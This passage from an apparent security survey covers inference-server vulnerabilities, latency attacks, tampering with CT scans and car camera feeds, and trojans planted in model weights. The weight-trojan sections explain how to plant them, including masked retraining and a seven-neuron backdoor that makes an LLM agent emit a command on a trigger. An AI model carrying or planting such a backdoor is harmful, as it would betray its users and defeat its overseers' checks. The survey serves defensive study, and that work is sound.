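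About a third of the vulnerabilities, 950, came from mishandling resources such as memory. Lai and colleagues also explain that such flaws are hard to find because a tester often has no independent way to know what a neural network should output, whereas a payroll program can be checked against a known correct total. Xiao and colleagues had noticed a related problem with fuzzers, which look for inputs that make a program run new parts of its code. A classifier runs almost every picture through the same layers, so the fuzzer gets little guidance on what to try next.

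### Flaws in inference servers

Companies usually run large language models on inference servers, programs that keep a model loaded and answer requests from many users at once. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers a sample of 929 bugs from five such programs. Their symptoms included crashes, hangs, slow responses and incorrect output, and more than 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash.

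A flaw in vLLM, one of the most popular of these programs, closely resembles the attacks of 2017. According to *CVE-2026-22778*, a February 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, vLLM replied to an invalid image with an error message that revealed an address in its memory. The leak reduced the number of possible guesses an attacker faced under ASLR from about 4 billion to about eight. An attacker could combine it with an overflow in a video decoder to run code on the server. The decoder came with OpenCV, the library in which Xiao and colleagues had found most of their flaws nine years earlier.

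vLLM's developers fixed the problem in version 0.14.1. The security company Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when the flaw became public, and noted that servers without video or other multimodal models were not affected. Another company, OX Security, advised anyone who could not update to turn off video models.

Other recent flaws are even easier to exploit. According to *CVE-2026-44222*, an entry from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, a text prompt could crash part of vLLM before version 0.20.0 if it spelled out the special marker that stands for an image. The crash happened because the software looked for image data that wasn't there. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, October 2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who could reach the server use up its memory without logging in.

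The newest case is a flaw in llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an optional component for sharing work between machines skipped a safety check when it received an empty block of numbers. An attacker could use this to crash the server or run code on it. The fix came out on 24 November 2026, two days before the public announcement.

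Attackers have already exploited flaws in related software. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026), published in August 2026, reported that attackers were stealing passwords and other secrets through MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects. The flaw let outsiders make the MLflow server send requests to internal addresses they could not reach directly. NVD's *CVE-2026-24779* describes a flaw of the same type in vLLM before version 0.14.1. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), also published in August 2026, described attacks on LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to different models. The intruders collected login details, kept their access and mined cryptocurrency.

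Attackers can get into some servers without an exploit because the owners have left them open to the internet. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzata*, a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found 7,675 exposed copies of Ollama, another program for running models locally. On 4,209 of them, or 54.8%, the names of the stored models suggested unauthorised use.

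The attackers in the MLflow and LiteLLM cases wanted credentials and computing power, which they can sell or use regardless of what the model does. The same access might have let them tamper with the model's answers, but it is less obvious how they would profit from that.

### Wrong answers from an intact language model

A server bug can corrupt a language model's answers without anyone taking over the server. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs that appear only when several requests overlap. Their fuzzer alters the timing and combination of requests instead of the contents of a file. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities in the serving systems vLLM and SGLang. The developers have confirmed ten, and two have CVE numbers.

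One of the bugs involves the KV cache, where the server keeps intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Under certain timing, one user's request picked up stale results from another's. The researchers tested the effect on maths problems with known answers, using an intact copy of the model Qwen3-8B. They ran each problem alone, then alongside a normal request, and finally alongside a request that triggered the bug. The normal request made no difference, but with the triggering request the model answered some problems wrongly, in fluent, well-organised text.

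The attacker could corrupt an answer but not control its content. Three unrelated triggering texts produced the same corrupted output, so the attacker's words were not leaking into the reply. As with Malheur, one person's input changed another person's result. The victim sees no error message and could easily blame the model for the mistake.

### Hangs and costly inputs

An attacker can also slow a model without exploiting a bug, as in the energy-latency attacks mentioned earlier. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a September 2026 survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues, calls these "latency attacks" and contrasts them with ordinary denial of service, which usually relies on a flood of requests. A latency attack can work with one request of normal size because the amount of computation depends on the input's content.

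NumPy's endless loop was a programming mistake, and fixing it removed the problem without making the software worse for honest users. A latency attack, however, slows a program that is working as designed. Hong studied such attacks on multi-exit models, which save time by classifying easy pictures after a few layers and running every layer only for hard ones. A small perturbation can keep the model's confidence low, so that it runs nearly all its layers on an easy picture. Hong's attack removed 90% to 100% of the time savings, and adversarial training gave little protection.

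The relative slowdown depends on how fast the model normally runs. Gu and colleagues report that, for a multi-exit model split between a small device and a cloud server, the attack raised the average time to about 11 milliseconds on two image datasets. This was a 22-fold increase on CIFAR-10, where the normal time was 0.5 milliseconds, but an increase of only about 50% on the other dataset, where the normal time was 7.4 milliseconds.

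Language models are more vulnerable to attacks that increase computation, because each additional word of output requires more of it. Some early attacks increased a language model's time and energy use about 30-fold, and one raised a commercial translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Such attacks had little effect on ordinary image classifiers, which do almost the same arithmetic for every picture. A later study measured an energy increase of at most about 3% on classifiers and could not reproduce the original results.

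Large slowdowns in one component can also shrink in the complete system. If a component normally takes a share s of the running time and an attack makes it a times slower, the whole system becomes

1 − s + s × a

times slower, provided nothing else changes. One attack on a driving system slowed the part that tracks moving objects by a factor of 454 on average, but the whole camera system by a factor of 28. Those figures fit the formula if tracking normally takes about 6% of the time. A factor of 28 is still dangerous, and the simulated car crashed in about 95% of the tests.

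Other attacks appear weaker when tested. Several try to overload object detectors with thousands of false candidate objects, which the software must sort through before reporting its results. An independent evaluation of four such attacks found that they did not carry over between versions of the same detector, and concluded that they could not seriously delay the detector when the sorting ran on a graphics chip.

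Gu and colleagues suggest limiting the work that each input can cause, for example by capping the number of candidate objects or generated words. The cap has to come before the step that requires heavy computation. One popular detector reports at most 300 objects by default, but it applies this limit after sorting the candidates, so the limit doesn't reduce the sorting work. A cap can also hurt honest users, since some questions need long answers and some street scenes contain many objects.

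An outside observer can find it hard to tell a bug from an input that requires a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues had eight clients use a vLLM server, which normally began each reply in about 12 milliseconds. A ninth client then repeatedly sent a valid request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received any part of a reply, and half of those waited more than 18 seconds for it to begin. The server reported no errors, and its speed returned to normal when the ninth client stopped. The researchers traced the delay to the central loop that serves every user, which kept losing access to the processor, though an operator might have blamed a prompt that needed heavy computation.

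## Images altered on hospital and vehicle networks

An intruder on the network between a sensor and a model can replace the true image with a false one in a valid format. Unlike a malformed file, the false image doesn't exploit a bug in the software that reads it, and every program along the way handles it correctly. Researchers have tried this attack with a hospital's CT scanner and a car's front camera.

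### How scans travel through a hospital

A CT (computed tomography) scanner X-rays the body in thin slices, which together make a three-dimensional picture. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe how hospitals transfer and store these slices. A workstation beside the scanner sends the slices in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, to a central server, which stores them. Radiologists then fetch them onto their own computers. Hospitals call this system a PACS (picture archiving and communication system).

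Many other machines can reach the PACS. Surgeons and oncologists open scans on computers in their own departments, and the assistant who books appointments may use a PC that also receives outside email. An intruder can therefore reach the scans from the internet even if the PACS isn't directly connected to it. An intruder who controls the central server can access every scan, but one who controls only a radiologist's computer is limited to the scans that person opens.

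With one hospital's full permission, the team carried out a penetration test, a break-in that looks for weaknesses. They went in at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the rest of the PACS. They then scanned a medical dummy and used this man-in-the-middle position to intercept and alter the images.

The scanner's workstation sent one copy of each scan unencrypted to an internal web viewer and another to the storage server over TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The team was surprised to find that the images sent over TLS were also readable. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

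### Adding and removing cancer

An attacker would struggle to fake a CT scan with an image editor, because the forgery has to look right across hundreds of slices and a radiologist may read the scan minutes after the patient leaves the machine. Mirsky and colleagues wanted malware to alter scans without human help, so they used a generative adversarial network. In this type of network, a generator makes fake images, a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and the two models are trained against each other until the fakes are hard to spot.

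The program cuts a small cube out of the lung scan, blanks the middle and has a generator fill the gap based on the surrounding tissue. The team trained one generator on cubes containing large nodules, the round growths that may indicate lung cancer, so it always fills the gap with a nodule. They trained another on cubes containing only tiny harmless nodules, so it fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy. The program then adds noise to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back.

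All the training data came from a free public collection of 888 scans, and each pair of models took 26 hours to train on one graphics card. Once trained, the program altered a scan in milliseconds.

### Testing the fakes on radiologists

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 100 scans, of which 70 were tampered and 30 authentic. For the first 80, they didn't know that the study involved tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans the team had added it to, and gave a clean result to 94% of those whose scans the team had removed it from. They judged that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Afterwards, only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise near one removal.

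The team then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the fakes in the other 20 scans. They still misjudged 60% of the injected cancers and 87% of the removed ones. The warning helped at least with the injected cancers, and one radiologist learned to recognise a pattern that revealed several of them. But the radiologists also called some genuine findings fake and had little confidence in their answers. This part of the study had only five patients of each kind, so the percentages amount to about 9 and 13 wrong readings out of 15.

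Mirsky and colleagues also ran the scans through a cancer-screening model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017. They state that it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered, but in their detailed results for the first 80 scans, it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients from whose scans the team had removed it. The most experienced radiologist also found cancer in 4 of those 30. The model was wrong about all 30 patients with added cancer.

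For comparison, the team tried a cruder attack that automatically pasted real nodules into healthy scans. One radiologist, who knew that some scans were fake, picked out all ten forgeries but also rejected three genuine scans. Pasted nodules cut across airways and don't match the surrounding noise, flaws that the generative model avoids.

Each half of the attack worked in a separate test. The penetration test used a dummy, and the scans that the radiologists read came from the public collection. The tests did not demonstrate a complete attack on a hospital, because no radiologist received an altered scan through a working PACS.

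### Why a robust model would still be wrong

Let x be the true scan of a healthy patient's lungs and x′ the same scan after an attacker has added a tumour. A tumour is much denser than healthy lung, which is mostly air, so adding one changes some values by far more than any usual limit ε. Even perfect robust accuracy within ε therefore gives no guarantee about the network's answer for x′.

Making ε larger makes things worse. Suppose z is a genuine scan of somebody who has cancer, and x′ lies within ε of z. A perfectly robust model must output "cancer" for every input that close to z, including x′, so its robustness guarantees the false diagnosis. If ε were also large enough that x′ lies within ε of x, the definition would require the model to classify x′ as "healthy" too, and no function can give both outputs for the same input.

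The attacker could even skip the generative model and send z itself under the healthy patient's name, provided that nobody notices the different body. The model would then classify an unaltered scan correctly. The error is in the link between the scan and the patient, which isn't in the pixels.

A person who looks at an ordinary adversarial example can usually see that the model is wrong. Here the experts make the same mistake as the model, so asking a doctor to check its answer gives little protection. The hospital needs other evidence, such as an earlier scan, another medical test or proof that the pixels came from the scanner.

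The generative model that forges a scan could leave statistical traces, which a separate detector might learn to find. Mirsky and colleagues tried an existing method that looks for breaks in the noise pattern a camera leaves on its pictures. It did not work on their scans without modification, because a CT scanner computes its image from many X-ray measurements, which changes the noise. Even a good forensic detector would miss a genuine scan of the wrong patient.

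Altering a scan may be harder to detect than altering the patient's record, although Raff and colleagues' objection that an intruder who can do the first could more easily do the second still has some merit. A false record contradicts the scan, and a doctor who opens both may notice. If the intruder alters the scan before anyone reads it, the radiologist writes the false record in good faith. Mirsky and colleagues suggest several people who might want to alter a scan, including an insurance fraudster who adds a small brain haemorrhage to his or her own. A blackmailer could alter a few scans and demand money to reveal which ones.

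### Fake stop signs on a car's internal network

Many cars now send camera pictures over an internal Ethernet network. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, considered a thief who wants to stop a car safely to steal it or its cargo. Commanding the brakes, gears and engine directly would be difficult, and carmakers better protect the network that carries those commands. The thief could more easily insert a picture of a stop sign into the video so that the driver-assistance software brakes the car.

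They assumed that the thief had already broken into another computer on the car's Ethernet network and could intercept traffic between the camera and the driver-assistance computer. The camera in their test car sent each uncompressed frame as 263 packets of pixels, each holding four or five rows. Nothing in the protocol proved that a packet came from the camera.

Their tool could alter the video in three ways. It could pause the camera and send complete fake frames. It could replace only a horizontal stripe, by getting fake packets to the receiver before the genuine ones. Or it could copy a stripe from the previous genuine frame, add a stop sign and send the altered stripe, so that almost everything except the sign matched the real scene. A stripe containing a stop sign needed 135 rows, about a tenth of the picture, and one containing a red light needed 65.

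The inserted sign is an ordinary photograph of a stop sign, so the attacker doesn't need gradients or a copy of the car's model. Unlike a sticker pattern, the photograph doesn't have to transfer from one model to another. Extra sensors may not protect the car much. Peri and Wool argue that driver-assistance systems put safety first and will react to a confident detection from a single camera.

The researchers tested the tool on a Kia Niro fitted with an experimental camera and computer, and used a public object detector, MobileNet, in place of a carmaker's software. The detector recognised the fake signs, but the study did not include a break-in or make a production car brake.

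### Looking for anomalies in the video

Peri and Wool first built detectors that only watch the traffic. Four use the information sent with each frame to check that its dimensions are right, that its number follows the last one, and that its timestamps advance as they should and agree with a real clock. Three others compare successive frames. One looks for nearly identical frames, which suggest someone is repeating a still image. The other two look for sudden changes, one in the overall mix of colours and the other in the positions of easily tracked points, such as corners.

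Together, the checks easily caught a basic attacker who kept sending the same picture of a stop sign. A more careful attacker can copy the expected dimensions, numbers and timestamps, so only the comparisons between frames can still reveal the attack. These comparisons worked well against complete fake frames. But on a large public collection of driving videos, both detectors of sudden change did no better than guessing when the attacker added a small sign to a copied stripe. The altered frame is nearly the same as the true one, and real signs come into view all the time.

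### Varying the width of each frame

Their better idea was to have the defender change something that the attacker can't predict. Before each frame, a separate unit tells the camera to use a randomly chosen width, and then checks that the frame arrives with that width. With b random bits there are 2ᵇ possible widths,

W = 1936 − 2k pixels, with k between 0 and 2ᵇ − 1.

Three bits give eight widths from 1936 down to 1922 pixels, a difference that people watching the video would hardly notice.

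A complete fake frame of the wrong width sets off an alarm. A stripe or small patch prepared for the wrong width doesn't, because the frame's stated width is still genuine. However, the fake sign comes out distorted. The receiver cuts the stream of pixels into rows of the requested length. If the attacker prepared rows of a different length, each row starts further out of place than the one above, so the sign smears diagonally. Its colours can also change, because each raw pixel records only red, green or blue, and the shift assigns values to the wrong colour.

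The camera sometimes responds one frame late, so the check accepts either of the last two requested widths. With eight widths, a complete fake frame of fixed width gets through with probability

1 − (7/8)² ≈ 23%.

If frames are independent, the chance of four getting through in a row is 0.234⁴, or about 0.3%. Peri and Wool assume a camera that takes 20 frames per second and a car that must detect the sign continuously for at least 2.58 seconds, or 52 frames in a row. The chance of 52 frames in a row getting through is less than one in 10³².

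In the road tests with three random bits, the longest run of complete fake frames was four frames, and such runs had a probability of about 0.2%. The test camera took only five frames per second, so the run covered 0.8 seconds of driving. At 20 frames per second, it would have lasted 0.2 seconds, and the best stripes and patches would have lasted 0.15 seconds. This assumes that a faster camera would let through the same number of frames.

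The 2.58-second requirement may overstate how long an attack must last. Wang and colleagues found that some commercial cars remember a sign after seeing it for one second, so a defence for those cars has to keep the fake sign from registering at all. A run of 0.2 seconds is still shorter than one second, but the margin is much smaller than the comparison with stopping time suggests.

Peri and Wool acknowledge a more serious weakness. They assume that the attacker can interfere with the video but can't read the instructions sent to the camera. An attacker who can read those instructions will know the width of each frame in advance, and can keep a fake ready for every possible width. Peri and Wool say that an authenticated connection between the camera and the computer would be a more complete solution, but considerably more complex.

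### Encryption, authentication codes and signatures

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. By itself, it doesn't always stop an attacker from changing the scrambled data blindly. To detect changes, the sender can attach a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag t computed from the image x, a counter n and a secret key k:

t = MAC(k, n, x).

The receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and rejects the image if the two tags differ. An attacker who replaces x with x′ can't produce the matching tag without the key k, however natural x′ looks. The counter prevents the attacker from resending an old frame with its old tag.

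To add a digital signature, the scanner signs the image with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Unlike a MAC that two devices use on a connection, a signature can stay with the file for years.

TLS uses keys and tags of this sort, so a properly configured connection should have stopped the man-in-the-middle attack at the hospital. It would not have stopped someone who had broken into the storage server, because TLS protects data only in transit. For this reason, Mirsky and colleagues thought the best way to detect tampering was for the scanner to sign each scan. If the signature also covers the patient's identity, it can expose a genuine scan filed under the wrong name. Signing only helps if the radiologist's viewing program checks the signature.

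### What hospitals use

DICOM files already have a place for signatures, and some suppliers offered signing in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any PACS use it. They also asked the hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, about encryption. The company replied that its customers did not encrypt their PACS traffic because "it is not common practice". Some old scanners and databases can't handle encrypted connections.

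Recent surveys suggest that little has changed, at least on servers reachable from the internet. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 internet scan in which only 4.6% of DICOM services supported TLS. More than a fifth of those used TLS 1.0, an outdated version. The DICOM standard describes encryption and signatures but doesn't require suppliers to provide them or hospitals to turn them on.

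Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, scanned between January and May 2026. After they had removed decoys and other false results, they counted 3,979 exposed servers that accepted connections from strangers, all without encryption. They also installed six DICOM products themselves, and none of the six encrypted images in transit or in storage. On a server like this, an intruder may not need a man-in-the-middle position, because the protocol includes a command for uploading images and most such servers probably accept it from anyone. (The researchers did not try, for ethical reasons.)

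Both surveys cover servers left open to the internet, and the hospitals responsible are probably not the most careful ones. Neither survey measures traffic inside hospitals, where CT-GAN's man-in-the-middle attack would take place.

Encrypting that internal traffic with TLS also carries a risk, because TLS relies on certificates that expire. Brüggemann and colleagues point out that an expired certificate can cut a medical device off from the rest of the hospital during treatment, and they conclude that encryption inside a hospital may not be worth the risk. Signing the scans looks like a better compromise, because a viewing program could still show the doctor a scan with a missing or expired signature, along with a warning.

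Hospitals are under pressure to improve security mostly because of crimes other than image tampering. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable and reports on new security guidelines from two American professional bodies. The best-known recent attacks on health organisations involved ransom demands and stolen records. Yaben and colleagues ran two decoy DICOM servers for 324 days and recorded 15 attempts to list patient records, 12 of them from a single academic institution that describes its network scans as harmless. The decoys mainly imitated search and retrieval, so they were poorly suited to detecting attempts to alter medical images.

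### What cameras use

Inside a phone or a car, the camera sensor usually sends its pixels to a processor over a short link called MIPI CSI-2. The standard version has neither encryption nor authentication, according to *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025), a white paper that proposes signing pictures as soon as the sensor takes them. Cheap, openly sold adapters can feed other video into the link as if it came from the sensor.

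Security researchers have paid little attention to the connection between the camera and the processor in autonomous vehicles. In *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers on the path from the scene to the model. Only one described an attack on this connection. Most of the others described attacks that altered the scene, shone light at the sensor or changed the model's input directly.

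The industry group behind the link has now designed a remedy, the MIPI Camera Security Framework, mainly for cars. The sensor and the processor prove their identities to each other, and then the sensor attaches authentication codes to its data. Carmakers can choose a cheaper version that only detects changes, or one that can also encrypt the pictures. The framework would block the attack that Peri and Wool describe if its protection extended to the driver-assistance computer. Their own defence is meant for cars that lack such protection and can't easily get it.

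Images need to be signed before anyone can tamper with them. Many tools for proving where a photograph came from sign it in ordinary software, after the pixels have crossed the unprotected link. If someone has fed fake video into the link, the software gives it a valid signature. Jang proposes signing in a protected area of the processor that the operating system cannot reach, which would also help keep the key secret. Key theft is a real concern because the security company ElcomSoft extracted the signing keys from Canon and Nikon cameras, and anyone with such a key can sign any picture.

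However, a car's software fills in missing colours, reduces noise, and crops and shrinks the picture before it reaches the model. Each step changes the data, so a signature made at the sensor no longer matches. Either the model's computer has to verify the raw picture and do all the processing itself, or each component has to check its input and sign its output. In both cases, an intruder who controls a trusted component can alter the picture after the check.

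Signing each frame does not protect against changes to the physical scene, because the camera will also sign a picture of a stop sign covered in stickers.

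## Malware that alters a deployed model

Malware on the computer that runs a model can change the model's parameters θ, so that even a signed image that arrives intact gets the wrong answer. The crudest attack overwrites parameters with zeros or random numbers, but this ruins nearly every answer, so the owner soon notices. A trojan is harder to notice because the model works normally until an input contains the trigger. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to an ordinary Trojan program, which acts in the background while the infected computer keeps working well.

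### How a trigger works

The three-input linear model from the start of this report can carry a trojan. Its weights are (2, 1, 0), and the input (1, 1, 0) scores 3, where a positive score is correct. Suppose the third value is almost always zero, like a corner pixel in a picture of a digit. An intruder who changes the third weight from 0 to −10 doesn't affect the score of any input whose third value is zero. But the input (1, 1, 1) now scores −7 instead of 3, so setting the third value to 1 acts as a trigger.

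This trojan also lowers robust accuracy. It changes the worst-case score from 3 − 3ε to 3 − 13ε, so an attacker can fool the model with a perturbation of about 0.23 instead of 1.

A deep neural network lets the intruder avoid that side effect, because many of its neurons output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose the intruder leaves the third weight at 0 and instead adds

−100 × max(0, x₃ − 0.9)

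to the score, where x₃ is the third value. The trigger still produces a score of −7, but raising x₃ from 0 to anything up to 0.9 has no effect. A test of robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 would give the same result as before the break-in. A trojan therefore lowers robust accuracy only if some perturbation within ε can set it off.

### Changing weights in memory

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who already runs code on the victim's computer with administrator privileges and has white-box access to the model, perhaps from taking apart another copy of the same product. The malware finds the model's parameters in the running program's memory and overwrites some of them. The file on disk doesn't change, so the trojan lasts only until the program next loads its parameters.

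The malware may have to download the new values, and a large download could alert intrusion detection software. One of the models was 184 megabytes. Costales and colleagues therefore developed masked retraining, which confines the trojan to a small number of parameters.

The attacker starts with some training data, copies part of it, adds the trigger to each copy and changes the copy's label to the answer the trojan should give. The attacker then averages the gradient of the loss with respect to each parameter over all this data, clean and triggered. A large average gradient means that changing the parameter would quickly lower the loss. The attacker selects the k parameters with the largest gradients in each layer and makes a mask M, which is 1 for those parameters and 0 for all others. Each training step then updates the change Δθ by

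Δθ ← Δθ − η · M · ∇J(θ + Δθ),

where η sets the size of the step. The mask keeps every unselected parameter at its original value. The triggered examples train the trojan into the selected parameters, while the clean examples keep the model's other answers correct.

In a variant, the attacker selects k adjacent parameters in each layer, so the malware overwrites one block of memory per layer instead of k scattered locations.

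### Results for the four models

The team tested a detector of malicious PDF files, a classifier of handwritten digits, a classifier of small photographs and a model that steers a car. The table shows the results of changing 10 or 100 adjacent weights in every layer. The first figure in each pair is clean accuracy after the change, and the second is the success rate on inputs with the trigger.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy before | 10 weights per layer | 100 weights per layer |
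|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF detector | 107,400 | 96.54% | 94.27% / 91.11% | 95.73% / 97.26% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 3.3 million | 99.24% | 88.15% / 24.25% | 98.24% / 98.60% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 45.9 million | 95.01% | 87.79% / 79.65% | 92.94% / 96.96% |
| Steering | 2.1 million | 98.05% | 98.62% / 99.73% | 99.98% / 99.93% |

Costales and colleagues called an attack effective if clean accuracy fell by no more than 5 percentage points and the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. Changing ten weights per layer was enough for the PDF detector and the steering model, and changing 100 was enough for all four models.

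Another attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier changed 250 weights in each of only four layers. These 1,000 weights were about 0.002% of the total, and their new values take up about 4 kilobytes. Clean accuracy was 92.15%, and the trigger worked on 92.79% of inputs. When blocks of adjacent weights were picked at random instead of using the gradients, clean accuracy fell to 89.00% and the trigger's success rate fell to 82.48%. Choosing the weights carefully helped, but random blocks still worked surprisingly well.

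The steering result is less impressive than it looks. The team counted a steering angle as correct if it was within 30 degrees of the right one, so a clean accuracy of 98.62% is weak evidence that the car would stay in its lane. By the same standard, the attack already counted as successful on a third of the triggered pictures before the model was altered. The trojan raised that share to nearly 100%, but the test used recorded pictures with a digitally added pattern, not a moving car.

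An attacker may not need much data. With 1% of the training data and 1,000 adjacent weights per layer, the attack was still effective on three of the models and narrowly missed the threshold on the PDF detector.

### Later attacks on weights

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, removed the need to know the victim model's parameters. Their attack replaces one narrow path through the model with a tiny, separately trained model that outputs a large number when it receives the trigger and nearly zero otherwise. The attacker needs to know only the architecture, so one prepared patch works on every model of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked every time on a typical copy of VGG-16, a large classifier, and the attack lowered clean accuracy by 0.24 percentage points. MobileNet-V2, a compact design for phones,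 lost 9.37 points because it has less spare capacity.

Large language models are vulnerable to similarly small changes. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) rewrote neurons that have almost no effect on a model's normal output. Much like the threshold in the linear example, each edited neuron stays near zero until the trigger appears. It then makes the model write one token (a word or part of a word) of the attacker's text, so longer texts require more edited neurons.

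In one study, editing seven neurons was enough to make an 8-billion-parameter model produce a short command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions. The researchers fitted the edit on 23 examples and saw no accidental triggering. The target was an AI agent, a model that can run commands on a user's computer, and a command of a few tokens can download and run a much longer program. However, the researchers measured what the model would write next in recorded sessions and did not let triggered agents act freely.

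### Altered models inside phone apps

Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, left the original weights alone and added a second, much smaller model beside them. This model looks for the trigger in the picture and produces a number m, which is 1 if it finds the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The altered model then outputs

m × (the attacker's answer) + (1 − m) × (the original answer).

The formula works as an "if" statement, but uses only arithmetic that the software for running neural networks already supports. The attacker doesn't have to retrain the original model or know how its developers trained it.

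The team trained the added detector on public photographs with images of the trigger blended in, starting from only five photographs of each trigger. They tested it on pictures taken by 30 volunteers. It found a warning icon on a phone screen in 89.3% of the pictures that contained one, but a handwritten letter T in only 58.1%. The 93.5% "success rate" in the paper's summary also counts pictures without a trigger that the detector correctly ignored. Adding the detector to five common image classifiers lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and added less than 2 milliseconds of processing time per picture.

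Li and colleagues then tried to insert altered models into 116 Android apps from Google Play, and 54 of the apps still ran normally. Twenty-one of those 54 had more than 100,000 downloads, and several handled payments or other financial services. In a traffic-sign app, a sticker made the altered model classify a stop sign as "no stopping".

Of the 62 apps that resisted, 34 did so because they checked whether anyone had repackaged them. The other 28 had models that the team's tool could not yet handle, so they were not really protected.

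The figure of 54 shows how many apps would accept an altered model, not how many users an attacker could reach. The attacker would still have to persuade people to install the repackaged app, intercept a model as the app downloads it, or get malware onto the phone. But ordinary security software may not help much. When the team submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, it flagged none of them.

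### Two claimed advantages over ordinary malware

Costales and colleagues argued that changing weights is more reliable than injecting malicious code. A small mistake in injected code can crash the program and alert the victim, but they said that changing weights cannot. Their claim is mostly right, because the program performs the same multiplications whatever the weights are. A bad weight produces a wrong answer or, at worst, a "not a number" value.

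But the malware still needs code to find the weights and overwrite them. If that code overwrites something else by mistake, the program can crash. A badly chosen patch can also attract attention by making the model less accurate. Changing ten weights per layer lowered the digit classifier's clean accuracy by 11 percentage points, and the trigger still failed three times out of four.

Costales and colleagues also argued that altering weights conceals the attacker's purpose. An analyst who captures malicious code can eventually work out what it does, even if its author tried to disguise it. They thought an analyst might be unable to do the same with a list of altered weights, which would make the damage much harder to limit. That was a reasonable view in 2020, and how well it has held up depends on the methods for detecting trojans described below.

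### Why not just change the output?

Malware with administrator privileges could simply replace the model's answers after the model has computed them, without gradients, training data or any knowledge of the parameters. An attacker who wants wrong answers immediately would therefore probably have no reason to use a trojan. The main reasons to use one are selectivity and stealth.

An object held up to a camera can trigger a trojan, so the attacker can choose when it activates without contacting the infected computer again. Ordinary code could respond to the same signal, but recognising a sticker in a street scene takes a trained model. An attacker who alters the victim's model can use the abilities it already has. This saves only limited effort, since DeepPayload's added detector was small, fast and easy to train.

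Malware that alters a deployed model can be hard to detect. Once it has changed the weights in memory, it can stop running, and the victim's own program will keep using the altered model. Qi and colleagues point out that antivirus software is likely to ignore changes to model files because it doesn't treat those files as important. They also showed that malware can alter a model while a program is loading it, leaving the file on disk untouched.

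An attacker can't easily make a change that is both hidden and lasting. A change made only in memory disappears when the program restarts, so the malware has to stay on the computer or come back to make the change again. A change to the model file survives a restart, but anyone who compares the file with the original will find it.

The objection also assumes that the attacker controls the computer where the model runs. Zeng and colleagues consider an employee who can edit a company's model before release but has no access to customers' machines. The employee can't change the output on those machines except by changing the weights. The same is true of a dishonest supplier. An attacker who causes memory errors may be able to change weights without having permission to write to them.

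### Checking that the weights are unchanged

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the data changes. An owner can store the hash of the approved parameters and later compare it with a new hash of the deployed parameters. This check detects one altered weight as reliably as a million, so changing only 1,000 weights doesn't help malware evade it, although the smaller download is less likely to raise suspicion.

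Qi and colleagues remarked that people who deploy neural networks seldom take even a simple hash check seriously. The owner also has to get the expected hash from a trustworthy source. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a matching checksum proves nothing about a model's behaviour if the attacker who supplied the file also supplied the checksum.

Hashing only the weights would miss an attack like DeepPayload's, which can leave every original weight in place. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes a similar attack on language models and recommends also hashing the computation graph, which specifies the model's operations and their order.

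A check made when the program loads the model can't detect a later change in memory. *FATCAT* (2026), a study of hardware faults in robots, suggests hashing the weights in memory at intervals. Checking all of them every time the model runs would slow it down, so the checks could focus on the layers most important for safety, or run while the model is idle.

Checking a random sample of the weights also works if the attacker needs the trojan to last. If a checker tests each block of weights with probability 1/10 on each pass, a trojan spread over four blocks has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of escaping one pass, but only a 1.5% chance of escaping ten. An attacker who needs the trojan for only a few seconds may still succeed before the checker finds it.

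Newer designs reduce the overhead of checking a model. *Sentry* (2025) computes the hashes on the graphics chip (GPU). *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes hardware that checks small codes hidden in the weights as the chip reads them. The check added 0.41% to the reading time for a small language model, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design. For very small devices, *Michscan* (2025) checks the model using power consumption, which doesn't require access to the parameters.

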